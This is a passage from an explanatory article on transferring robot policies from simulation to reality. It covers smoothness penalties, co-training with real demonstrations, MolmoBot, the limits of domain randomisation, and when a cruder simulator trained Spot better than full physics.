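The teacher can be a poor example for a student that has less information, though. Suppose the teacher is given the side a cupboard door opens on, so it always reaches straight for the correct edge. A student that can't see the hinges can't reliably copy this, and may guess wrong half the time. It should first look for the hinges or tug the door gently, but the teacher never needed to do either. Aljalbout and colleagues describe how Radosavovic and others addressed this kind of mismatch in a walking humanoid by having the student learn from its own rewards as well as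 from the teacher.

### Why smooth movements transfer better

Engineers can also discourage behaviour that depends on fine details of the simulator. A common way is to subtract a penalty from the reward for large or abrupt actions:

$$R'_t = R_t - \lambda_1\|a_t\|^2 - \lambda_2\|a_t - a_{t-1}\|^2.$$

The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ scale the penalties. If an action is a motor command between −1 and 1, switching from one extreme to the other in one step adds a penalty of $4\lambda_2$, while making the same change in 20 equal steps adds only $0.2\lambda_2$ in total.

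Motor lag shows why smoothness helps. Suppose a real motor responds to commands with a time constant $\tau$ of 30 ms, while the simulated motor responds instantly. If the policy moves a joint back and forth $f$ times per second, the real movement is smaller than the simulated one by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(2\pi f\tau)^2}}.$$

The real movement is about 2% smaller at one cycle per second and 53% smaller at ten. The simulator's error is the same in both cases, but it hardly affects the slow policy. A penalty on abrupt actions would also have lowered the scores of Sims's swimming creatures for twitching their way through the water.

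Aljalbout and colleagues report that some teams also penalise speed, acceleration or power use, and that others build smoothness into the training algorithm instead of the reward. Mysore and others found that, for a quadrotor drone, changing the algorithm worked clearly better than adjusting the reward.

If penalties are too strong, the robot gets the most reward by standing still, and it is discouraged from jumping, which needs some abrupt force. Penalties also don't stop a policy from exploiting the simulator's quirks gently. For example, a robot that slides smoothly along a wall incurs almost no penalty.

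### Mixing in real demonstrations

The methods so far can work without any real data in training. If engineers have a few real demonstrations, they can train one policy on those and simulated demonstrations together, which is called co-training. Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, minimised a weighted sum of the policy's errors on the two datasets:

$$\mathcal L = \alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{sim}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_{\text{real}}.$$

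In practice, $\alpha$ is the probability that a training example comes from simulation rather than from real data.

The researchers collected 50 real demonstrations per task with a robot arm and 20 per task with a humanoid. They also had two kinds of simulated data. Matched simulations had the same goal and types of object as the real task, and roughly the same camera view. General simulations came from a collection of kitchen tasks not designed around the real ones. The table shows success rates on the real robots, in percent.

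| Task | Real data only | With matched simulation | With general simulation | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm: counter to sink | 44 | 67 | 58 | 72 |
| Arm: counter to cabinet | 38 | 72 | 53 | 72 |
| Arm: close a cabinet door | 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Humanoid: move a cup | 65 | 95 | 80 | 85 |
| Humanoid: put milk on a shelf | 50 | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| Humanoid: pour out a ball | 65 | 85 | 70 | 90 |
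| Reported average | 45.3 | 81.1 | 76.8 | 83.2 |

Simulated data helped on every task. Using both kinds of simulation raised the average by 38 points, but the cabinet door task accounts for 15 of those, and without it the average gain is 27 points. The reported average for general simulation looks too high, since the six figures in that column average 73.5.

Co-training also helped with situations missing from the real demonstrations. When the researchers removed all real demonstrations with the object in the middle of the workspace, the humanoid trained on real data alone succeeded in 43% of attempts with the object there. Adding matched simulation data to the training raised this to 100%.

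For the cup task, with 20 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations, the best value of $\alpha$ was 99%. Real demonstrations made up 2% of the total, so if all the demonstrations were about equally long, training used each real one about half as often as each simulated one. At an $\alpha$ of 99.9%, it would have used each real one a twentieth as often. The few real demonstrations were still important, as shown by the fall in success from 95% to 60% as $\alpha$ rose beyond 99%.

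The match between simulation and reality still mattered. Success on the cup task fell from 95% to 70% when the simulated camera was in its default position instead of roughly where the real one was. Most of the tasks involved picking things up and putting them down, and Maddukuri and colleagues left precise insertion for future work.

### A robot arm trained without real robot data

Ai2, a non-profit research institute, tested whether enough variety in simulation could make real demonstrations unnecessary. *MolmoB0T* (2026) describes MolmoBot, a set of policies trained on 1.7 million simulated demonstrations from over 94,000 indoor environments, with more than 11,000 different objects to pick up. Hand-written planning programs produced the demonstrations, and the policies learned to imitate them.

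The researchers varied the lights, surface textures, friction, inertia, joint damping, and the cameras' positions and viewing angles. They disturbed the planner's movements in proportion to the size of each movement, so the data included small mistakes and how to recover from them. When the planner dropped an object, it tried again, and training gave extra weight to these retries. Generating the data took about 6,500 GPU hours and cost one or two cents per demonstration.

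Each policy controlled a real arm in four rooms, with 30 attempts per room to follow instructions such as "put the banana in the basket". The comparison included π0 and π0.5, Physical Intelligence models trained on over 10,000 hours of real robot data. MolmoBot-Pi0 has the same network design as π0 but learned its robot skills only from the simulated data.

| Policy | Robot data | Kitchen | Workroom | Bedroom | Office | Total |
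|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoBot | Simulated | 21 | 27 | 26 | 21 | 95/120 (79.2%) |
| MolmoBot-Pi0 | Simulated | 16 | 18 | 7 | 15 | 56/120 (46.7%) |
| π0.5 | Real | 19 | 8 | 3 | 17 | 47/120 (39.2%) |
| π0 | Real | 6 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 11/120 (9.2%) |

MolmoBot's lead over π0.5 is far too large to be chance, but the two differ in design as well as training data. Comparing MolmoBot-Pi0 with π0 is fairer because their networks have the same design. MolmoBot-Pi0, trained on simulated data, succeeded 56 times, while π0 succeeded 11 times.

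Camera position explains part of MolmoBot's lead. The π models' robot-specific training came from DROID, where the outside camera usually looks over the robot's left or right shoulder. The kitchen was the room with that kind of view, and there π0.5 succeeded 19 times and MolmoBot 21. MolmoBot had trained with cameras all around the workspace, so unfamiliar views hurt its performance less. This is an advantage of randomisation, but a team with real robots could also get some of it by moving their cameras.

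"Trained only in simulation" also needs qualifying, because MolmoBot builds on a model that had already learned from a large collection of images and text. The researchers froze the part that processes images so that it wouldn't adapt to the simulator's look. As with recent networks trained on GTA images, much of the policy's visual knowledge came from other data.

Opening doors was harder. A specialist version succeeded in 77.7% of simulated attempts, but a real two-armed robot on wheels opened a door in only two of nine attempts. Hardware faults spoiled several of these, so the result is weak evidence of the policy's true success rate. In other attempts, the robot couldn't grasp handles on the right side of the door, which were rare in the training data.

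The paper credits scale and diversity for MolmoBot's success, but its own smaller experiments support scale more clearly. On the real robot, increasing the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 50,000 improved picking, while adding more types of object soon stopped helping and adding more environments made little difference. Each real-robot result comes from only 30 attempts, and even the smallest set of environments may have been varied enough.

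MolmoBot also had less opportunity to exploit the simulator than a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Its planners followed a fixed sequence of reaching, grasping, lifting and placing rather than searching for whatever scored highest. But the researchers kept only successful demonstrations, so a grasp that worked only because of faulty simulated physics could still have entered the data.

### What random friction can't fix

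Randomising a parameter varies only the effects that the simulator's equations connect to it. For a block of mass $m$ sliding under a push $F$, the simulator might use

$$m\dot v = F - \mu m g.$$

If the usual friction coefficient is $\bar\mu$ and the program draws $\bar\mu + \delta$ instead, this becomes

$$m\dot v = F - \bar\mu m g - \delta m g.$$

Drawing a new friction coefficient is therefore equivalent to keeping the old one and adding a constant force, $-\delta m g$, while the block slides. No choice of $\delta$ gives a force that changes with speed. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, do the same calculation for a whole robot. Each set of parameters is equivalent to adding a torque at every joint, and the simulator's equations determine which patterns of torque are possible. They conclude that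 randomisation works only if the real gap matches one of these patterns.

That condition is stricter than necessary. In the earlier example of a block whose friction was 0.375 at high speed and 0.5 at low speed, no single coefficient reproduced its motion. But a policy that can stop with any coefficient from 0.375 to 0.5 would leave 54 cm to stop from 2 m/s, and the real block needs only 51 cm. *DROPO* (2022), which uses recorded data to choose the parameter ranges, found something similar in a test between two simulators. The training simulator lacked an effect present in the target, so the method widened its ranges, and the resulting policy worked in the target.

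Wide ranges helped in these cases because they covered the consequences of the missing effect. A wide friction range can't do this for the sliding wall, because the sliding rule doesn't depend on friction. A policy that cuts corners by sliding succeeds in every variant, which makes the shortcut look more dependable.

To remove the shortcut, engineers have to vary the rule itself, which they will only do if they suspect it is wrong. Suppose cutting a corner scores 1 if the robot slides and 0 if it stops on contact, while going around the corner scores 0.9 either way. If the simulated robot stops on contact in a fraction $p$ of attempts, cutting the corner averages $1-p$. Training to maximise the average score therefore favours going around only when $p$ is above 0.1, while training to maximise the worst-case score favours it for any $p$ above zero.

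Some methods try to prepare policies for simulator errors that nobody has identified. An older one, random force injection, pushes the simulated robot with new random forces at every step. *Crossing The Gap* (2020) notes that this is easier to tune than many separate parameters. But these forces average zero, so they don't reproduce consistent errors, such as those caused by a real joint that always sticks at a certain angle.

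Cha and colleagues instead add torques from a small neural network with random weights. The weights change between attempts but not during them, so within an attempt the same situation always produces the same disturbance. One network might weaken a knee whenever it bends far, and another might make an ankle drag at high speed. Cha and colleagues report that policies trained this way transferred to TOCABI, a 100 kg humanoid, and coped better with unfamiliar conditions than policies trained with existing methods. Akkaya and colleagues had also used random networks to cover effects missing from their simulated hand. Extra torques can't represent some errors, such as the filled-in mug handle.

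*PolySim* (2025) varies the rules by training one policy in several simulators at once, which should discourage behaviour that works in only one of them. Its premise is that a mixture of simulators can come closer to reality than any single one. This is plausible as long as they don't all share the same wrong rule.

### The price of variety

Wider ranges can make a policy too cautious. Suppose engineers include floors as slippery as ice, with $\mu = 0.1$, where the robot needs 51 cm to stop from 1 m/s. A policy that can't tell floors apart may then start braking half a metre from every shelf, even though 10 cm would be enough on the real floor. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that such policies can be conservative even on a robot that matches the simulator's standard settings, and that tasks needing speed and accuracy suffer most. Automatic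 widening may not prevent this, because it continues until the policy begins to fail, which may be far beyond any conditions the real robot will meet.

A policy that adapts can be less cautious, because it can sense how slippery a floor is and doesn't have to treat every floor as ice. *PrivilegedDreamer* (2025) argues this for policies that estimate the hidden parameters. Engineers can also introduce variety gradually. In *HuMBLE* (2026), a Unitree G1 humanoid walked with overly stiff ankles when the researchers first ran their policy on it, so they added randomly uneven ground to the training. They still started training on flat ground so that the robot could learn to move naturally first.

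*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* recommends measuring the important parameters as well as is practical and randomising only what remains uncertain. If measurements put $\mu$ between 0.45 and 0.55, the robot needs at most 11.3 cm to stop, so tolerating the whole range means allowing about an extra centimetre for braking.

Defenders of broad randomisation reply that engineers never know everything that is uncertain. They argue that with enough variety, a policy can't specialise in any one simulator and has to learn to adapt, so it can handle reality as another variant even if no simulated variant matches it exactly. OpenAI's hand and MolmoBot are the best evidence for this view, because both worked on real robots that they hadn't trained on, even though their simulators had known faults.

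But varying the simulator helps only with the properties that are varied. OpenAI's researchers still had to correct how the fingers bent, and MolmoBot struggled with door handles on the side it had rarely seen. There is also no general theoretical guarantee. According to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), all known limits on the gap after domain randomisation assume that the policy chooses from a finite set of actions, whereas most robot controllers can vary their commands continuously.

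## When does a cruder simulator serve better than an accurate one?

Correcting a simulator and randomising it both take work, and sometimes engineers can leave out the troublesome physics instead. Truong and colleagues tried this in 2022 with four-legged robots. On a real robot, policies trained without any leg physics did better than policies trained with it.

### Teaching Spot to cross a lobby

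As with LoCoBot, the robot had to reach a given spot in an unfamiliar building, here up to 30 m away, using a depth camera and an estimate of its position. Once a second, the policy set how fast the robot should move forwards, move sideways and turn. The researchers trained policies for three robots (Unitree's A1 and AlienGo, and Boston Dynamics' Spot) in two simulators, Habitat and iGibson.

The study compared two kinds of training. With full physics, a simulated walking controller turned each command into joint torques, and the Bullet engine updated the robot's motion 240 times a second. With direct movement, the program placed the robot where the command would have taken it, or left it in place if the move would have caused a collision.

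The real tests took place in a 325 m² office lobby furnished with sofas, tables and bookshelves. For each type of training, Spot attempted five routes with each of three separately trained policies, so each row of the table covers 15 real attempts. The routes averaged 10 m. The simulated attempts followed the same routes through a scan of the lobby.

| Training | Success in simulation | Success in reality | Commands per real attempt |
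|---|---|---|---|
| Full physics, Habitat | 60% | 40% | 108 |
| Full physics, iGibson | 20% | 67% | 77 |
| Direct movement, Habitat | 93% | 100% | 26 |
| Direct movement with measured noise, Habitat | 80% | 100% | 23 |

At its top speed of 0.5 m/s, Spot needs at least 20 commands to walk 10 m straight ahead, so the policies trained with direct movement were close to that minimum. The policies trained with full physics commanded lower speeds and often got stuck around obstacles.

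The iGibson policies trained with full physics did much better on the real Spot robot than in simulation. A likely reason is that the simulated legs could become unstable at high speeds, while the real ones didn't.

Five routes through one building are a small test. Even if the 15 attempts were independent, 15 successes would be compatible with a true success rate of 78%, and they weren't independent, because one awkward sofa could make all three policies fail on the same route. The results are at least consistent, since the four versions of direct-movement training succeeded in all 60 of their attempts, while full physics succeeded in 16 of 30. Spot's collision avoidance stayed on throughout and stopped it 10 cm from obstacles, so the scores reflect each policy combined with that safety system.

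### More practice or fewer bad habits?

Truong and colleagues give two explanations. One is that direct movement is much faster to simulate, so the policies get more practice. In a comparison using the A1 in Habitat, three days of training with direct movement provided 500 million steps of experience, while seven days with full physics provided 50 million. The policies with more practice succeeded 12 percentage points more often, even in tests with full physics, which they had never encountered.

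The other explanation is that policies trained with full physics overfit to it. A1 policies trained this way in Habitat succeeded 49.8% of the time there, but only 22.3% in iGibson. Lack of practice doesn't easily explain this drop, because the policies and buildings were the same in both simulators. Both simulators use the Bullet physics engine, so the policies may have depended on details of how Habitat sets it up. Part of the drop may also come from a change of walking controller, because the researchers trained with one and ran some tests with another, although they say that only the simulator changed.

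They also found that the drop in success rate from switching simulators tended to grow with training. For the A1, it rose from 7.8 percentage points after 12 million steps to 27.2 after 50 million. They interpret this as increasing overfitting, but a policy with a higher success rate can also lose more points. If switching simulators always halves the success rate, a policy that starts at 10% loses 5 points and one that starts at 50% loses 25.

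The policies trained with direct movement had 500 million steps of practice and the full-physics policies had 50 million, so comparing them can't show whether the amount of practice or the type of physics made the difference. Training with direct movement for only 50 million steps would help to separate the two. Truong and colleagues favour practice as the explanation, but they also say that they trained the full-physics policies until performance stopped improving, in which case more training of the same kind might have added little.

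The argument about speed is weaker now than it was in 2022 because simulators have become much faster. But a faster simulator doesn't help if its model doesn't match the real robot.

### Why the missing physics didn't matter

Spot's built-in walking controller turns a commanded speed into leg movements and keeps the robot upright. Boston Dynamics doesn't publish its code, so Truong and colleagues had to simulate a different controller. Their full-physics simulator was more detailed than the direct-movement one, but not necessarily more accurate about where Spot would end up.

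Let $u$ be the distance that the policy commands for the next second, and let the real robot move $u + e_{\text{real}}$. Direct movement predicts $u$, so it is wrong by $|e_{\text{real}}|$. Full physics predicts $u + e_{\text{sim}}$, which is closer to reality only if

$$|e_{\text{sim}} - e_{\text{real}}| < |e_{\text{real}}|.$$

Suppose the policy commands Spot to move 50 cm. The real robot moves 48 cm, but the one in the full-physics simulator stumbles and moves only 35 cm. A simulator that directly moves the robot the commanded distance is off by 2 cm, while the full-physics simulator is off by 13 cm.

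The researchers measured how well the real Spot followed 6,000 random one-second commands in an empty room. Its average error was close to zero. When they commanded all directions at once, the typical error was about 5 cm/s forwards and 6.5 cm/s sideways. A policy that checks its position every second can correct errors of this size. The errors grew with speed, so the researchers limited Spot to 0.5 m/s, which is partly why direct movement was a good approximation.

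They then added random errors of the measured size to the direct-movement simulator. The policies trained with this noise took shorter routes in reality, and their score, which combines success with directness, rose from 83 to 88 or 89. The gain is uncertain with so few attempts, but it suggests that a few measurements of the whole robot can be more useful than detailed equations for its legs. The approach resembles Jakobi's, since the simulator only had to be roughly right about the walls and about how the robot responds to commands.

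This kind of abstraction depends on a reliable low-level controller. If Spot slipped on ice whenever it tried to turn, a policy trained with direct movement would never have practised slowing down first. Truong and colleagues acknowledge this dependence, and say that dexterous manipulation and low-level walking can't be learned with direct movement and need accurate simulators. In Hwangbo and colleagues' work on ANYmal, the policy controlled the joints itself, so an unrealistic motor model was enough to make the real robot fall before completing a step.

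Engineers can sometimes make more tasks suitable for abstraction by changing what the policy controls. Aljalbout and colleagues cite research in which policies for robot arms transferred better when they commanded joint velocities. They also cite work in which manipulation policies transferred better with a fast controller that regulates how stiffly the arm responds to contact. Such a controller can react to an unexpected bump before the policy chooses its next action.

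### Which errors can a simulator afford?

Benjamin Recht argues in *Reticulating Splines* that nobody knows in advance how accurate a simulator has to be. He describes a study of autonomous driving in which a simple model of the car's motion, updated infrequently, did as well as a more accurate one that included forces. Complicated systems often look simple when there are only a few ways to control and observe them. For example, a gas contains countless colliding molecules, but someone compressing it with a piston notices only its pressure.

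Recht also warns that small modelling errors can be disastrous once a policy starts reacting to their effects. A model has to be "perfect in exactly the right places", and engineers usually can't tell beforehand where those are.

His example concerns robots whose low-level controllers are always on. Let $x_t$ be a joint's distance from its target and $u_t$ the motor command, with

$$x_{t+1} = a x_t + b u_t, \qquad u_t = -k x_t.$$

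Together these give $x_{t+1} = (a - bk)x_t$. We can therefore estimate only $a - bk$ from recordings made with the controller on. Suppose $k$ is 0.4 and the error shrinks to 80% of its size at each step. A model with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$ and a model with $a = 1.2$ and $b = 1$ both fit this perfectly.

If a new policy replaces the controller and reacts more strongly, with $k = 2.5$, then $a - bk$ is −0.25 in the model with $a = 1$, so the joint overshoots but quickly settles. In the other model it is −1.3, so each overshoot is 30% larger than the last. Engineers could tell the models apart by adding known test signals directly to the motor command, but Aljalbout and colleagues note that manufacturers usually restrict access at this level.

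The same algebra explains why Truong and colleagues could ignore the legs. While the controller stays the same, an engineer needs only the combined behaviour, which both models reproduce correctly. Learning a new way to walk changes $k$, so the separate values of $a$ and $b$ then matter.

*Task-Relevant Feature-Dynamics Fidelity Enables Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Transfer for Robotic Ultrasound Scanning* (2026) trained a policy in simulation to move an ultrasound probe, then tested it on an artificial body part. Neither realistic individual images nor success in simulation was enough to predict success in the real test. For the policy to transfer, the simulator also had to reproduce how the relevant features of the image changed when the probe moved.

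Suppose that at each step, feedback removes 20% of the probe's position error and a constant fault in the image adds 1 mm. The error settles at 5 mm, where feedback removes as much as the fault adds. But if the simulator misrepresents how the image responds to movement, the policy may learn the wrong correction. If that correction increases the error by 5% at each step, the probe keeps drifting away from its target.

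A deliberately inaccurate simulator can produce a better policy than an accurate one. If some floors are more slippery than others, a robot trained at the true average friction will brake too late on the slippery ones. If it trains at the lowest friction instead, it learns to stop in time on all of them. Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom agent likewise did best after training in a neural network's copy of the game that they had made more random than the network's predictions.

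### Does more realism help robot arms?

The most direct recent comparison is *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which reports more than 10,000 trials on a real two-armed robot. The team trained a vision-language-action model entirely in simulation, with 100 demonstrations for each of five tasks, such as pressing a bell and stacking bowls.

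One experiment compared three levels of image realism. Real-world success rose with each level, but only marginally from the middle level to the highest. The middle level used ray tracing, which follows the paths of light through the scene, and the highest level did so in more detail. Spot's walking controller could compensate for missing leg physics, but the robot in this experiment had nothing comparable between its camera and its policy. Spot's policies also used depth instead of colour, and depth is easier to simulate.

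Jin and colleagues compared realistic physics settings with extreme values for gravity, friction and bounciness. The realistic settings helped, but less than realistic images did. The test changed only the values of these parameters, so it doesn't show whether a better contact model would help. The policies also learned by imitation, which gave them little opportunity to search for ways to exploit the distorted physics.

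In another experiment by Jin and colleagues, less realism worked better. Changing the background at every simulation step, which doesn't happen in a real room, gave an average real-world success rate of 21.0% across the five tasks, compared with 15.4% when the background changed only between attempts. Moving the camera at every step also worked better than moving it between attempts, at 26.7% compared with 20.8%. They think the constant changes taught the policy to attend to the objects instead of the scenery. A simulator can therefore be unrealistic in whatever the policy should ignore.

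### Walking and hammering

In Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026), Lee contrasts learning to walk with learning to hammer a nail. The robotics company Figure trained a humanoid to walk in simulation, and the policy worked on the real robot without changes. Lee explains the difference by quoting Brian Machado, head of the robotics company Bracket Bot, who said of dancing that "the floor doesn't do anything". The same point applies to walking.

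A floor pushes back and its friction matters, but it stays in place, whereas a hammer can turn in the hand. If a simulator misses 2 degrees of slip at each blow, after ten blows the hammer is 20 degrees from its predicted angle. With the head 25 cm from the hand, this puts the head nearly 9 cm off, enough to miss the nail. A policy could learn to watch the hammer and adjust its grip, but only if training gave it a reason to.

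Walking may be a task for which engineers can make the physics accurate enough, and the examples don't show that it needs less accurate physics. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a high-fidelity simulator, thousands of simulated robots with different physical parameters, and rapid torque feedback on the real robot. *Physical AI* reports that transfer from simulation to reality is now routine for legged robots when training combines random variation with learned motor models.

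The hammering example is weaker because it comes from a 2017 experiment with a simulated hand. According to Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of to get more data*, reinforcement learning with rewards for partial progress took 50 hours and produced an awkward grip. Adding 25 human demonstrations cut the time to about six hours and improved the grip. The awkward grip might have failed on a real robot, but the experiment doesn't show that it did. Poor simulated friction also can't fully explain the grip, since demonstrations improved it in the same experiment.

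Jin and colleagues provide a real test. They trained their policies first by imitation, then by reinforcement learning in simulation without randomising the scene. The table shows success rates before and after the reinforcement learning.

| Task | Simulation | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Stack two bowls | 33% → 60% | 21.2% → 59.2% |
| Press a bell | 11% → 42% | 0% → 36.9% |
| Place an empty cup | 23% → 65% | 6.8% → 34.8% |
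| Pick up two bottles | 10% → 48% | 0% → 26.5% |
| Hit a block with a hammer | 15% → 52% | 0% → 9.6% |

The hammer policy improved by 37 points in simulation but less than 10 on the robot, while the bowl-stacking policy improved even more in reality than in simulation. This fits Lee's argument, though the experiment doesn't isolate contact as the cause, and hammering also needs accurate aim. The gap in hammering could also have causes other than exploitation during reinforcement learning, since a separate policy that learned only by imitation, with every feature of the scene randomised, succeeded in 49% of simulated attempts and 11.5% of real ones.

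Even so, reinforcement learning in this imperfect simulator raised the average real-world success rate from 5.6% to 33.4%. Training in a simulator can therefore be useful before the simulator is accurate enough for reliable hammering, though Lee is right that a small error can ruin a technique.

Experts disagree about how much farther training on varied simulations can go. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild, told Understanding AI that a policy trained to adapt to enough simulated environments and robot bodies should also adapt to the real world. Most of the experts interviewed for the article were less optimistic. MolmoBot's developers, who also rely on variety, limited their claims to rigid and hinged objects and described tight insertion, cloth, rope and food as open problems. Physical Intelligence used 176 real demonstrations, about eight hours of data, to teach a robot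 to turn a sock inside out.

### What decides how much detail a task needs

Engineers can safely leave something out of a simulator mainly when another part of the real system will handle it. Spot's controller handled balance, so the simulator didn't have to model it. If the policy itself has to balance the robot or grip a tool, the simulator needs to model how the policy's commands affect the feet or fingers.

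Whether a cruder simulator serves better also depends on whether the policy can detect and correct an error in time. Spot could correct a 5 cm error with its next command, but a robot that squeezes an egg too hard can't undo the damage. Errors are more serious when they persist, as when a hammer has turned in the robot's hand, or when the policy's corrections make them larger.

A crude simulator may be good for training but poor for choosing between finished policies. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* recommends a realistic simulator for choosing between them.

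One task can need different amounts of detail at different stages. A robot that fetches a mug could learn to cross the kitchen with direct movement and learn to grasp with full contact physics. If it already has a grasping routine that works 95% of the time, the simulator can leave out the fingers too and place the mug in the hand in 95% of attempts. Video games do almost the same when a player presses a button to pick something up, and this is a reasonable model of a robot if the robot has a real grasping routine to carry out that action.
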